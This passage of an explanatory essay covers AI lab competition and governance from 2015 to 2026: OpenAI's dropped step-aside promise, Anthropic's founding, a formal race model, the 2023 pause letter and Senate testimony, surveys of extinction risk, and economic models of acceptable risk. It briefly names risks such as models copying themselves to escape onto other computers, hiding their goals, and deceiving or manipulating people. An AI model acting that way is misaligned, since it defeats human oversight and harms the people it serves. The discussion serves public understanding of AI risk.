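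The principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 also omit the promise to step aside. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that the company will no longer do so. That slightly overstates the change, because OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in August. In the new principles, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This might achieve some of what the Charter intended, but the principles don't specify what would trigger such cooperation, and they let OpenAI keep competing. Altman also promises to be open about when, how and why the principles change, but he does not say whether the old commitment stands. Fortune's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026) reports that the company also dropped the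 wording about safety from its mission statement.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had a separate AGI clause that is easy to confuse with this one. It would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, but would not have required OpenAI to stop building anything. Willison (2026), who traced the clause's wording over the years, found that it appeared to end the day after the new principles came out.

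### Anthropic breaks away

The promise was at the top of a ranked list of safety demands that Dario Amodei, then a senior figure at OpenAI, gave Altman while the company was negotiating Microsoft's 2019 investment, according to a New Yorker investigation quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*. Altman agreed to the demands, but in June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. Altman denied that it existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. If the provision worked as he described, an investor could have stopped OpenAI from joining a safer rival.

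Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. The New Yorker's account draws on memos by Amodei and Sutskever, who both later started competing companies, as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) points out. Its details therefore call for some caution. Still, the quarrel over the merger provision fits the founders' decision to set up a company whose safety commitments they could control.

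### Reasons for joining the race

Altman's 2015 argument, that someone will build AGI anyway, is the simplest. A 2020 survey gives it some support. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the survey found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But few of the 72 could have paid for anything like Sutskever's $10 billion of hardware, so there were far fewer serious contenders. The argument also shows only that one company achieves little by staying out, not that joining helps. Each company that joins makes the argument more convincing to the next.

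The case for founding these companies also depends on the claim that a careful builder is better than a careless one. That is plausible in general, but the founders could not agree on who was careful. Hassabis and his colleagues had asked Google for an ethics board, but Musk and Altman still feared what DeepMind would do. Sutskever and Brockman came to fear what Musk would do, and Amodei stopped trusting Altman. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) argues that the companies race because they are afraid of each other, and the emails support this for the early years. If each founder believes he is the safest, most of them must be wrong, so a founder's sincere belief in his own caution is weak evidence that he is careful.

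In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic added the scientific argument that safety researchers need to study the best models, because some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some safety techniques work only on large models. Legg had made a similar point to Yudkowsky in 2008. This is a strong argument for access to frontier models but a weaker one for building and selling them, since a company could in principle let outside researchers study its models. Founders who doubted that rivals would allow this had a practical reason to build their own.

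Anthropic also tried to do the research without speeding up its competitors. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and initially used it for safety research rather than releasing it. By the time it released Claude in March 2023, ChatGPT was already public and the gap between Claude and the best public systems had shrunk.

Finally, a leading company might change how the others behave, which Amodei calls the race to the top. In his account, competitors can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and published analyses of the risks help society oversee the whole industry. Responsible practices also attract talented people, so other companies copy them to keep up. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies "become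 much more interested" in the practice.

He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he concedes that a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, despite many mistakes, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

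The hiring story makes it plausible that companies copy practices that candidates can see and that require little sacrifice. It is weaker evidence that they would copy a decision to release a model six months late, since that gives competitors six months to get ahead. Amodei notes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. A company could therefore accept somewhat less influence in order to speed up AI development less, so the case for leading depends on how much influence it would lose by not leading.

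### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analysed this sort of competition two years before OpenAI existed. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random level of skill, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

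A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When nobody knows how skilled any team is, each one faces the same choice. Cutting its safety by a small amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. It stops cutting when the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

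*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

When *µ* = 1, abandoning all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible difference in skill. Two teams with full enmity then each choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance is 80 percent. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for other combinations, all with *µ* = 1.

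| Teams and enmity | No team knows anyone's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | All teams know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity makes things worse in every column here. So do more teams, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Adding teams then makes the winner more likely to be very skilled, and a very skilled team has little need to take risks.

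Information about where teams stand in the race raises the risk because teams can see when dropping precautions might help them win. A team that knows it is weak will drop them to catch up, and a leader who sees a rival close behind will drop them to stay in front. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The participants had far less at stake than a company does, but falling behind affected them in the direction the model predicts.

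Later models suggest that secrecy has drawbacks too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that repeatedly decide how fast to advance, in which hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. This is compatible with the earlier result. In a single race, knowing a rival's strength helps a team decide how much to gamble, whereas firms that have agreed to go slowly need to see whether the other is cheating. The same paper cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more companies, more of it goes towards speed.

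Armstrong and his co-authors assume that all teams have the same motives, so they don't test the claim that a careful newcomer helps. Their model can easily be extended to test it. If a third team that always takes full precautions joins the race between two teams with *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 and no information, it wins only about 4 percent of the time. The other two respond by cutting their own precautions slightly, which cancels out the benefit and leaves the chance of disaster at about 50 percent. If the third team instead behaves like the others, the chance rises to 67 percent. So in this version of the model, a careful company does almost no good by entering, and a company that enters with good intentions but then gives way to competition does considerable harm.

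A careful company could do more good by changing the race itself. If it found precautions that hardly slowed anyone down, skill would matter more relative to recklessness, which the model represents as a higher *µ*. With *µ* = 2, two teams that know nothing about each other's skill take full precautions even at full enmity. Publishing safety techniques, as Anthropic's race to the top requires, might have this effect. Armstrong and his co-authors doubted that anyone could change *µ* much, because it depends largely on the technology, but they thought the best hope was to favour research in which taking risks brings little advantage.

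The model also assumes that the first AI determines the outcome. This assumption fits a sudden intelligence explosion better than a long series of releases in which companies can learn from one another's accidents. The percentages are therefore of little use as forecasts for actual companies.

### What each founding did to the race

DeepMind had almost no competition when OpenAI began. OpenAI became a second serious contender and Anthropic a third. Both hired many of their researchers from existing labs, so the effort they added was not entirely new. Sutskever came from Google, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. But the new companies made the competition for researchers fiercer. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers", and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk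 told Brockman that without the best people, "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, also thought OpenAI might be helping Google. He wrote to Musk in January 2018 that a lab which published its research but couldn't afford to compete might be "making things worse", because Google could easily copy its advances. He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla to get the money it needed to compete.

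Armstrong and colleagues thought the best way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. The Charter's promise to assist a rival was a step toward merging, but the founders kept starting separate companies. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

If DeepMind had remained alone, it would have had no rival to race, and in the model a lone team has no reason to skimp on safety. But one company would also have controlled AGI, which Musk and Altman had set out to prevent. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won. Someone who feels that way about a competitor winning has an *e* close to 1, and will accept a greater risk of disaster to build AGI first.

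## 2023: the warning becomes public and official

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months senators were asking about dangers that the founders had discussed mostly in emails and blog posts. The company set out its position in *Planning for AGI and beyond* on February 24, 2023. It expected AGI to bring a serious risk of "misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". It added that a misaligned superintelligence, or a dictatorship with a large lead in AI, could do the world grievous harm. Some people in the field thought these risks were fictitious, but OpenAI wrote, "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential".

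In practice, this meant releasing gradually stronger models, so that society could adapt and OpenAI could learn from its mistakes while they were small. OpenAI left most of the stricter guardrails for later. It wrote that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training a new system, and for the leading developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. It also favoured independent audits before each release, but put off the details until later in the year.

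In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared OpenAI to an ExxonMobil that promised to do everything environmentalists wanted as soon as climate change became a real threat. The comparison is a little unfair, because oil was already damaging the climate and OpenAI's models could not yet end the world. Waiting can be reasonable if you will know when to stop waiting, but OpenAI gave no test for recognising that point.

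### The six-month pause

Less than a month later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter that quoted the "at some point" sentence and replied, "We agree. That point is now." *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It listed dangers including propaganda, lost jobs, "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation.

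The labs were supposed to use the time to agree on safety rules that would ensure any system that met them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", with outside experts checking that the labs followed them. If the labs would not stop quickly, governments were supposed to make them. Companies could have kept selling their existing products and doing most of their research, but the leading ones would have had to halt their largest training runs immediately.

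The institute drafted the letter in consultation with experts, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but few people at the leading labs did, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not.

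Musk launched xAI in July, two months before the pause he had asked for would have ended. This did not strictly contradict the letter, since a new company could hire researchers and train its first models without going beyond GPT-4. But it means a pause would have hindered Musk very little while holding back the companies he was about to compete with. His signature is therefore weaker evidence of a willingness to stop than Altman's would have been.

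### Licences for later models

Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on May 16. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about jobs, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that he still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said he most feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he added. He did not mention extinction in either answer.

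Altman was more specific about remedies. According to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability. Developers would have to test, for example, whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent auditors would check the results. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business by taking away its licence, and Altman agreed. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted existing regulators to deal with particular uses of AI.

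Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to AGI. That would have exempted everything OpenAI was selling. How soon licensing would have affected the company depended on where the agency drew the line. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a limit on computing power would be easiest, but that he would prefer to define dangerous abilities. Speaking off the cuff, he gave the examples of helping to create novel biological agents and manipulating a person's behaviour or beliefs. He had already told Senator Josh Hawley that models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election coming the next year, so GPT-4 itself might have needed a licence under the second test.

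His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was also weaker than his answers. In it, he suggested that the government "consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements". Registration is the weaker requirement because a company may only have to tell the government what it is doing, rather than wait for permission as it would for a licence.

Six days after the hearing, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for international control in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and this time they named existential risk. They proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would inspect the most powerful AI projects, test whether they met safety standards and restrict how developers used the resulting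 systems. The three also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capabilities grew each year, an idea similar to what Amodei proposed in 2026.

Again, they exempted current systems, whose risks they compared to those of other internet technologies. They suggested that companies could start following some of the future agency's rules voluntarily, but didn't say which ones OpenAI would adopt or when.

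They also argued against simply banning superintelligence. Building it was getting cheaper and more people were trying, so stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. But the same trends would make their inspectors' work harder too. If an agency could find every project above its threshold, it could also enforce a ban above that threshold, and if it couldn't find them all, it would miss the people most likely to ignore its standards. The better argument for inspection is that companies and governments have less reason to hide from inspectors who will let them continue.

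### Twenty-two words

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that task with work on other dangers to whole societies, naming pandemics and nuclear war.

More than 350 people had signed by that day, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped invent modern neural networks and had just left Google to speak more freely. Two of xAI's founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, are also on the list. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no Meta leaders had signed.

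Anyone who signed accepted that AI might cause human extinction, and that the chance was high enough to be worth reducing. They also agreed that reducing it deserved a similar priority to preventing pandemics and nuclear war. They did not have to believe that an AI catastrophe was as likely as either, because a small chance that everyone dies could deserve as much effort as a larger chance of a war that most people survive.

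The sentence gives no probability or date, so someone who put the risk at 1 percent could sign next to someone who put it at 90, whether they thought the danger was five years away or a hundred. "Extinction from AI" could mean a system that nobody can control, or a terrorist using AI to design a virus. The wording covers only extinction, so signatories did not have to take a position on a future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

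The sentence also contains no remedy and makes no one in particular responsible for finding one. "Mitigating" a risk means reducing it, and the two comparisons don't imply that anyone must give up the technology. Governments can work to prevent nuclear war while keeping their nuclear weapons, and scientists can study dangerous viruses to prevent pandemics. Altman could sign the statement and then train a larger model without breaking any promise, since it restricted neither present nor future systems.

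People with opposite policies could agree on the statement because it proposed no remedies. Bengio and Russell, who had helped with the pause letter, thought that stopping for a while would reduce the risk, while Amodei thought that running a careful company at the frontier would. Each could read his own plan into "mitigating". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the omission was deliberate, because a long list of proposed remedies "dilutes the message". He wanted to show that the worry was common, and called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private.

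A professor of AI criticized the statement's vagueness in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*, saying that a warning worded this way was bound to cause alarm and should have included an explanation of the concerns behind it. That is a fair criticism if readers were meant to judge the danger for themselves, because the sentence contains no argument. It works better as testimony, because after May 30 nobody could say that only outsiders feared extinction, though critics soon called the warnings marketing. But the signatures don't show that the companies agreed on how to prevent extinction, or on how much money or time they would give up to do so.

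### Voluntary promises and compulsory tests

In July the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These included testing new models for dangers such as biological and cyber misuse before releasing them. The promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then available, which exempted GPT-4 and Anthropic's new Claude 2 but covered the next generation. That made the commitments more immediate than the licensing scheme Altman had described, but the companies faced no set penalty for breaking them.

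Four days later, on July 25, Amodei (2023) went further in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, urging senators to make such tests compulsory for all new models and to forbid the release of any that failed. Developers would also have to test models at regular points during training, before they became too dangerous. These rules would have applied to Anthropic's own next model. He wrote that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

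Amodei emphasised the danger of misuse rather than loss of control. Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether its models could help someone carry out a biological attack. The models could fill in some of the steps that usually take specialised expertise, but only incompletely and unreliably. Amodei thought there was a substantial risk that models could fill in all the missing steps within two or three years. The extra safeguards that several developers added in 2025 fit his forecast, although those developers had not confirmed the danger and had only been unable to rule it out.

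He based the forecast on a simple calculation. A model's power, he said, depends roughly on the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by their speed and by the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Multiplied together, the low figures give nearly sixfold growth a year and the high ones twentyfold. Even at the low rate, the total grows more than thirtyfold in two years. Thorstad's examples from chess and protein folding show that thirty times the inputs does not make a model thirty times as capable, but the calculation explains why Amodei wanted rules for models that did not exist yet.

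He called existential risk "at least potentially real", but thought it was too abstract and distant for Congress to tackle directly. He suggested it might be best to practise on more imminent dangers. Tests for biological misuse would give regulators experience in deciding when to hold a model back, but would not necessarily reveal whether a model was hiding its goals.

### Why nobody paused

The six months ended in September without a pause. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute co-founder who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected one and that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". In March, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) had suggested that the labs wanted to pause but felt pressure to keep up with one another, and that this pressure would ease if they all publicly promised to stop.

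Competition explains why no lab stopped on its own, but not why neither Altman nor Amodei asked the Senate for the moratorium that the letter proposed as a fallback. A moratorium would have bound their American rivals too, so they evidently had other objections. Amodei had told senators that if the United States gave up the technology, it would hand its power to "adversaries who do not share our values". The institute thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

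In September 2026, Amodei gave a different reason. He wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or manipulation, so studying them to learn how to align more powerful systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

The institute answered in 2023 that a pause would mainly give people time to coordinate. Companies could agree on how to proceed more safely, while governments could set up regulators, start tracking large amounts of computing power and build a system of audits. The institute admitted that this would take longer than six months, but hoped a pause would help create the political will to do it.

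Amodei's objection is strong against a pause for alignment research but much weaker against one for building institutions. In his own testimony, he had described the science of testing AI systems as in its infancy and asked Congress to fund it. Researchers could have worked on that science with existing models, as Anthropic's biology study showed. The pause had a different weakness. In 2023 no developer could have proved a much stronger model "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", so the labs would either have resumed without meeting the letter's standard or stayed stopped indefinitely. Many people who would accept a six-month delay would not have accepted an indefinite one.

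When the six months ended, the institute noted in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) that Congress had held hearings and the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law. The letter may have helped, but ChatGPT had probably made hearings likely even without it.

### Bletchley Park

On November 1 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes during the Second World War. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a joint declaration. Its main passage on danger, reproduced on LessWrong in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, covers deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The governments saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but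 did not mention extinction.

Rival governments now listed loss of control among their shared concerns, about eight months after OpenAI felt the need to say that it did not regard such risks as fictitious. They agreed on much less about what to do. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* said that developers of the most powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. It "encourage[d]" developers to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. A company that ignored this would have broken no rule, whether its model was on sale or still in training.

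## 2023 to 2026: how likely is catastrophe, and do the benefits justify the risk?

Several people who build AI have estimated how likely a catastrophe is, which the governments at Bletchley Park did not do. Axios reports that Elon Musk has put his p(doom) at around 20 percent, within Amodei's range of 10 to 25, and that Geoffrey Hinton more recently gave 10 to 20 percent. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has gone as high as 99.99 percent. As reported, none of these figures has a time frame, so Musk's 20 percent could cover the next decade or the rest of history. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

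### Surveys and forecasts

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. In autumn 2023, the researchers asked about half of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Two smaller groups received slightly different versions of the question.

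A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasting, and specialists in subjects such as AI. Participants had incentives to forecast well and to persuade each other.

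The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In May and June 2026, it asked them to imagine two futures (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Who and when | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
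| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people can't control AI, no date | 10% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
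| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |

These groups were estimating different things. A virus designed with AI that killed a billion people would meet the 10 percent threshold without necessarily being an existential catastrophe. Permanent disempowerment without mass deaths would count for the researchers, but not in either of the tournament's questions. Each of the panel's two figures also assumes a particular rate of progress, so neither is an overall estimate.

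Forecasts depend on how a question is worded, even when the outcome is the same. The researchers gave a median of 10 percent to a catastrophe caused by loss of control and 5 percent to one caused by AI in any way, although the second includes the first. When Grace and colleagues asked about timing, the combined forecast gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of every occupation becoming automatable only by 2116. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw the odds of some other unlikely events gave much lower estimates.

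Survey estimates also depend on who answers. Only 15 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and respondents who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of a Harvard event nearly the same question and found a median answer of about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median. People who go to an event about AI catastrophe are probably more worried than most. But AI researchers aren't an ideal sample either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of them, though highly skilled in machine learning, knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety.

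The surveys do show that people outside the companies share the company heads' worry. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of Grace's respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Of all respondents, 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Like Altman and Amodei, they expected large benefits and took the danger seriously.

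### What the forecasters got wrong

Forecasters have a poor record of predicting how fast AI improves. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that language models scored much higher on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than participants expected, and that superforecasters underestimated them most.

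Later forecasts also lagged behind AI's progress. In 2023, Grace's respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved one, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. This is consistent with the 60 percent forecast, but few of those experts can have expected a proof within about a year.

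This record gives experts who underestimated progress a reason to raise their estimates of catastrophe, because the panel put the risk at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Someone who accepts those figures, treats the two futures as the only possibilities, and gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance would put the overall risk at 3.6 percent. If events persuade them that the chance of rapid progress is 60 percent, their estimate rises to 6.8 percent.

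But the settled questions don't test the rest of the argument. A model's math score doesn't show whether it would seek power, or whether governments would react in time to a first disaster. People who underestimate progress in AI's abilities might also underestimate progress in controlling it. The record also doesn't help much in choosing between the superforecasters' 2 percent and the specialists' 12 percent, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall across the 38 questions.

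The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. It reports that the worried group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12 percent. The two sides worked together to find the questions that would be settled by 2030 and would most change their minds, which is a better use of such estimates than averaging them.

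### What the companies promise

Amodei set out the benefits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the essay inspired and describes its central idea as a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compare AI to electricity in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They note that the average lifespan had grown by about 23 years by the end of the twentieth century, and credit much of the gain to advances that electricity enabled or accelerated. They want to speed up science and economic growth, and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" to use as they choose. They add that none of this will happen automatically, because a technology this powerful could also concentrate power in a few hands.

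Together, the two pictures imply that AI might do as much for people in ten years as the last century did, including adding two decades to their lives. Independent experts expect a smaller but still large effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panel members gave a 35 percent chance that AI's importance by 2040 would match that of electricity, and another 35 percent that it would be greater. Of the experts, 57.5 percent thought AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive.

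When describing the benefits, neither company says how much risk they would justify. An economist has calculated what the limit might be.

### Jones's model

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run a powerful AI for as many years, *T*, as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption per person by a rate *g* and brings a chance *δ* that everybody dies. If *c*₀ is consumption at the start and *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing that a person gets from consuming *c*, society should choose the *T* that maximises

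*e*^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀*e*^(*gT*))

The first part is the chance of surviving, which shrinks as *T* grows. The second is how good life is for the survivors, which improves. For simplicity, Jones has all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount for ever. The best moment to stop is when another year's growth is worth exactly as much as the lives it puts at risk:

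*u*(*c*) ÷ (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* ÷ *δ*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption (*u*′ is the wellbeing from a little extra consumption). American estimates put a year of life at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio starts at about 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, because a year of life brings them more wellbeing and an extra dollar adds less.

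Suppose AI brings growth of 10 percent a year, five times the American average, and a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. The right side is then 10, and society should run the AI until the value of life rises from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the value of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption. It reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction is 33 percent.

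Economists often assume that the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster than that. If each doubling adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before (a "relative risk aversion" of 2), the value of life reaches 10 when consumption is up by 57 percent. Society stops after 4.5 years, having run a 4 percent risk. At a risk aversion of 3, it stops after 2.4 years, having run a 2 percent risk.

The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2 percent instead of 1, the right side is 5, which is below 6, so society should not run the AI at all, even with log utility. Jones calls his 1 and 2 percent figures "completely made up". A government can't use the surveys to determine which of these cases it is in, because they don't establish whether the total risk is nearer 1 percent or 20.

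### Longer lives

In a second version, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk. Society either never uses the AI or adopts it immediately and faces a single risk that everyone dies. He then calculates the highest risk worth accepting, allowing for AI to improve health as well as incomes. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. In the more hopeful cases, AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200.

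| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The middle row shows why health matters so much. In the model's units, the future is worth 325 without AI and 342 with 10 percent growth. Even infinite consumption raises it only to 350, because wellbeing has a ceiling and Americans are already most of the way to it. Fast growth and a halved death rate together raise it to 458, because people get twice as many years of a life that was already good. Giving up a certain 325 for a chance at 458 makes sense if the chance of losing everything is below 29 percent.

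So the companies' best argument is medicine, and their promises of abundance add little to it, at least for countries that are already rich. Jones's model also implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption would benefit them more.

The 29 percent limit applies to a choice between now and never. Jones acknowledges that safety research might lower the risk, in which case waiting could be best. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would disagree and set a lower limit.

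### Surgery or Russian roulette

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book had convinced Altman of the danger. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless something changes.

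His simplest calculation considers only people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises their life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 97 percent.

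That figure depends heavily on its assumptions. It gives a year of life in the year 3300 the same weight as next year, for example. Bostrom also tries discounting the future by 3 percent a year, so that a year of life a century away counts for about a twentieth of one now. By his formulas, the limit then falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit without discounting would be 33 percent. These are still enormous risks, but much nearer to Jones's figures.

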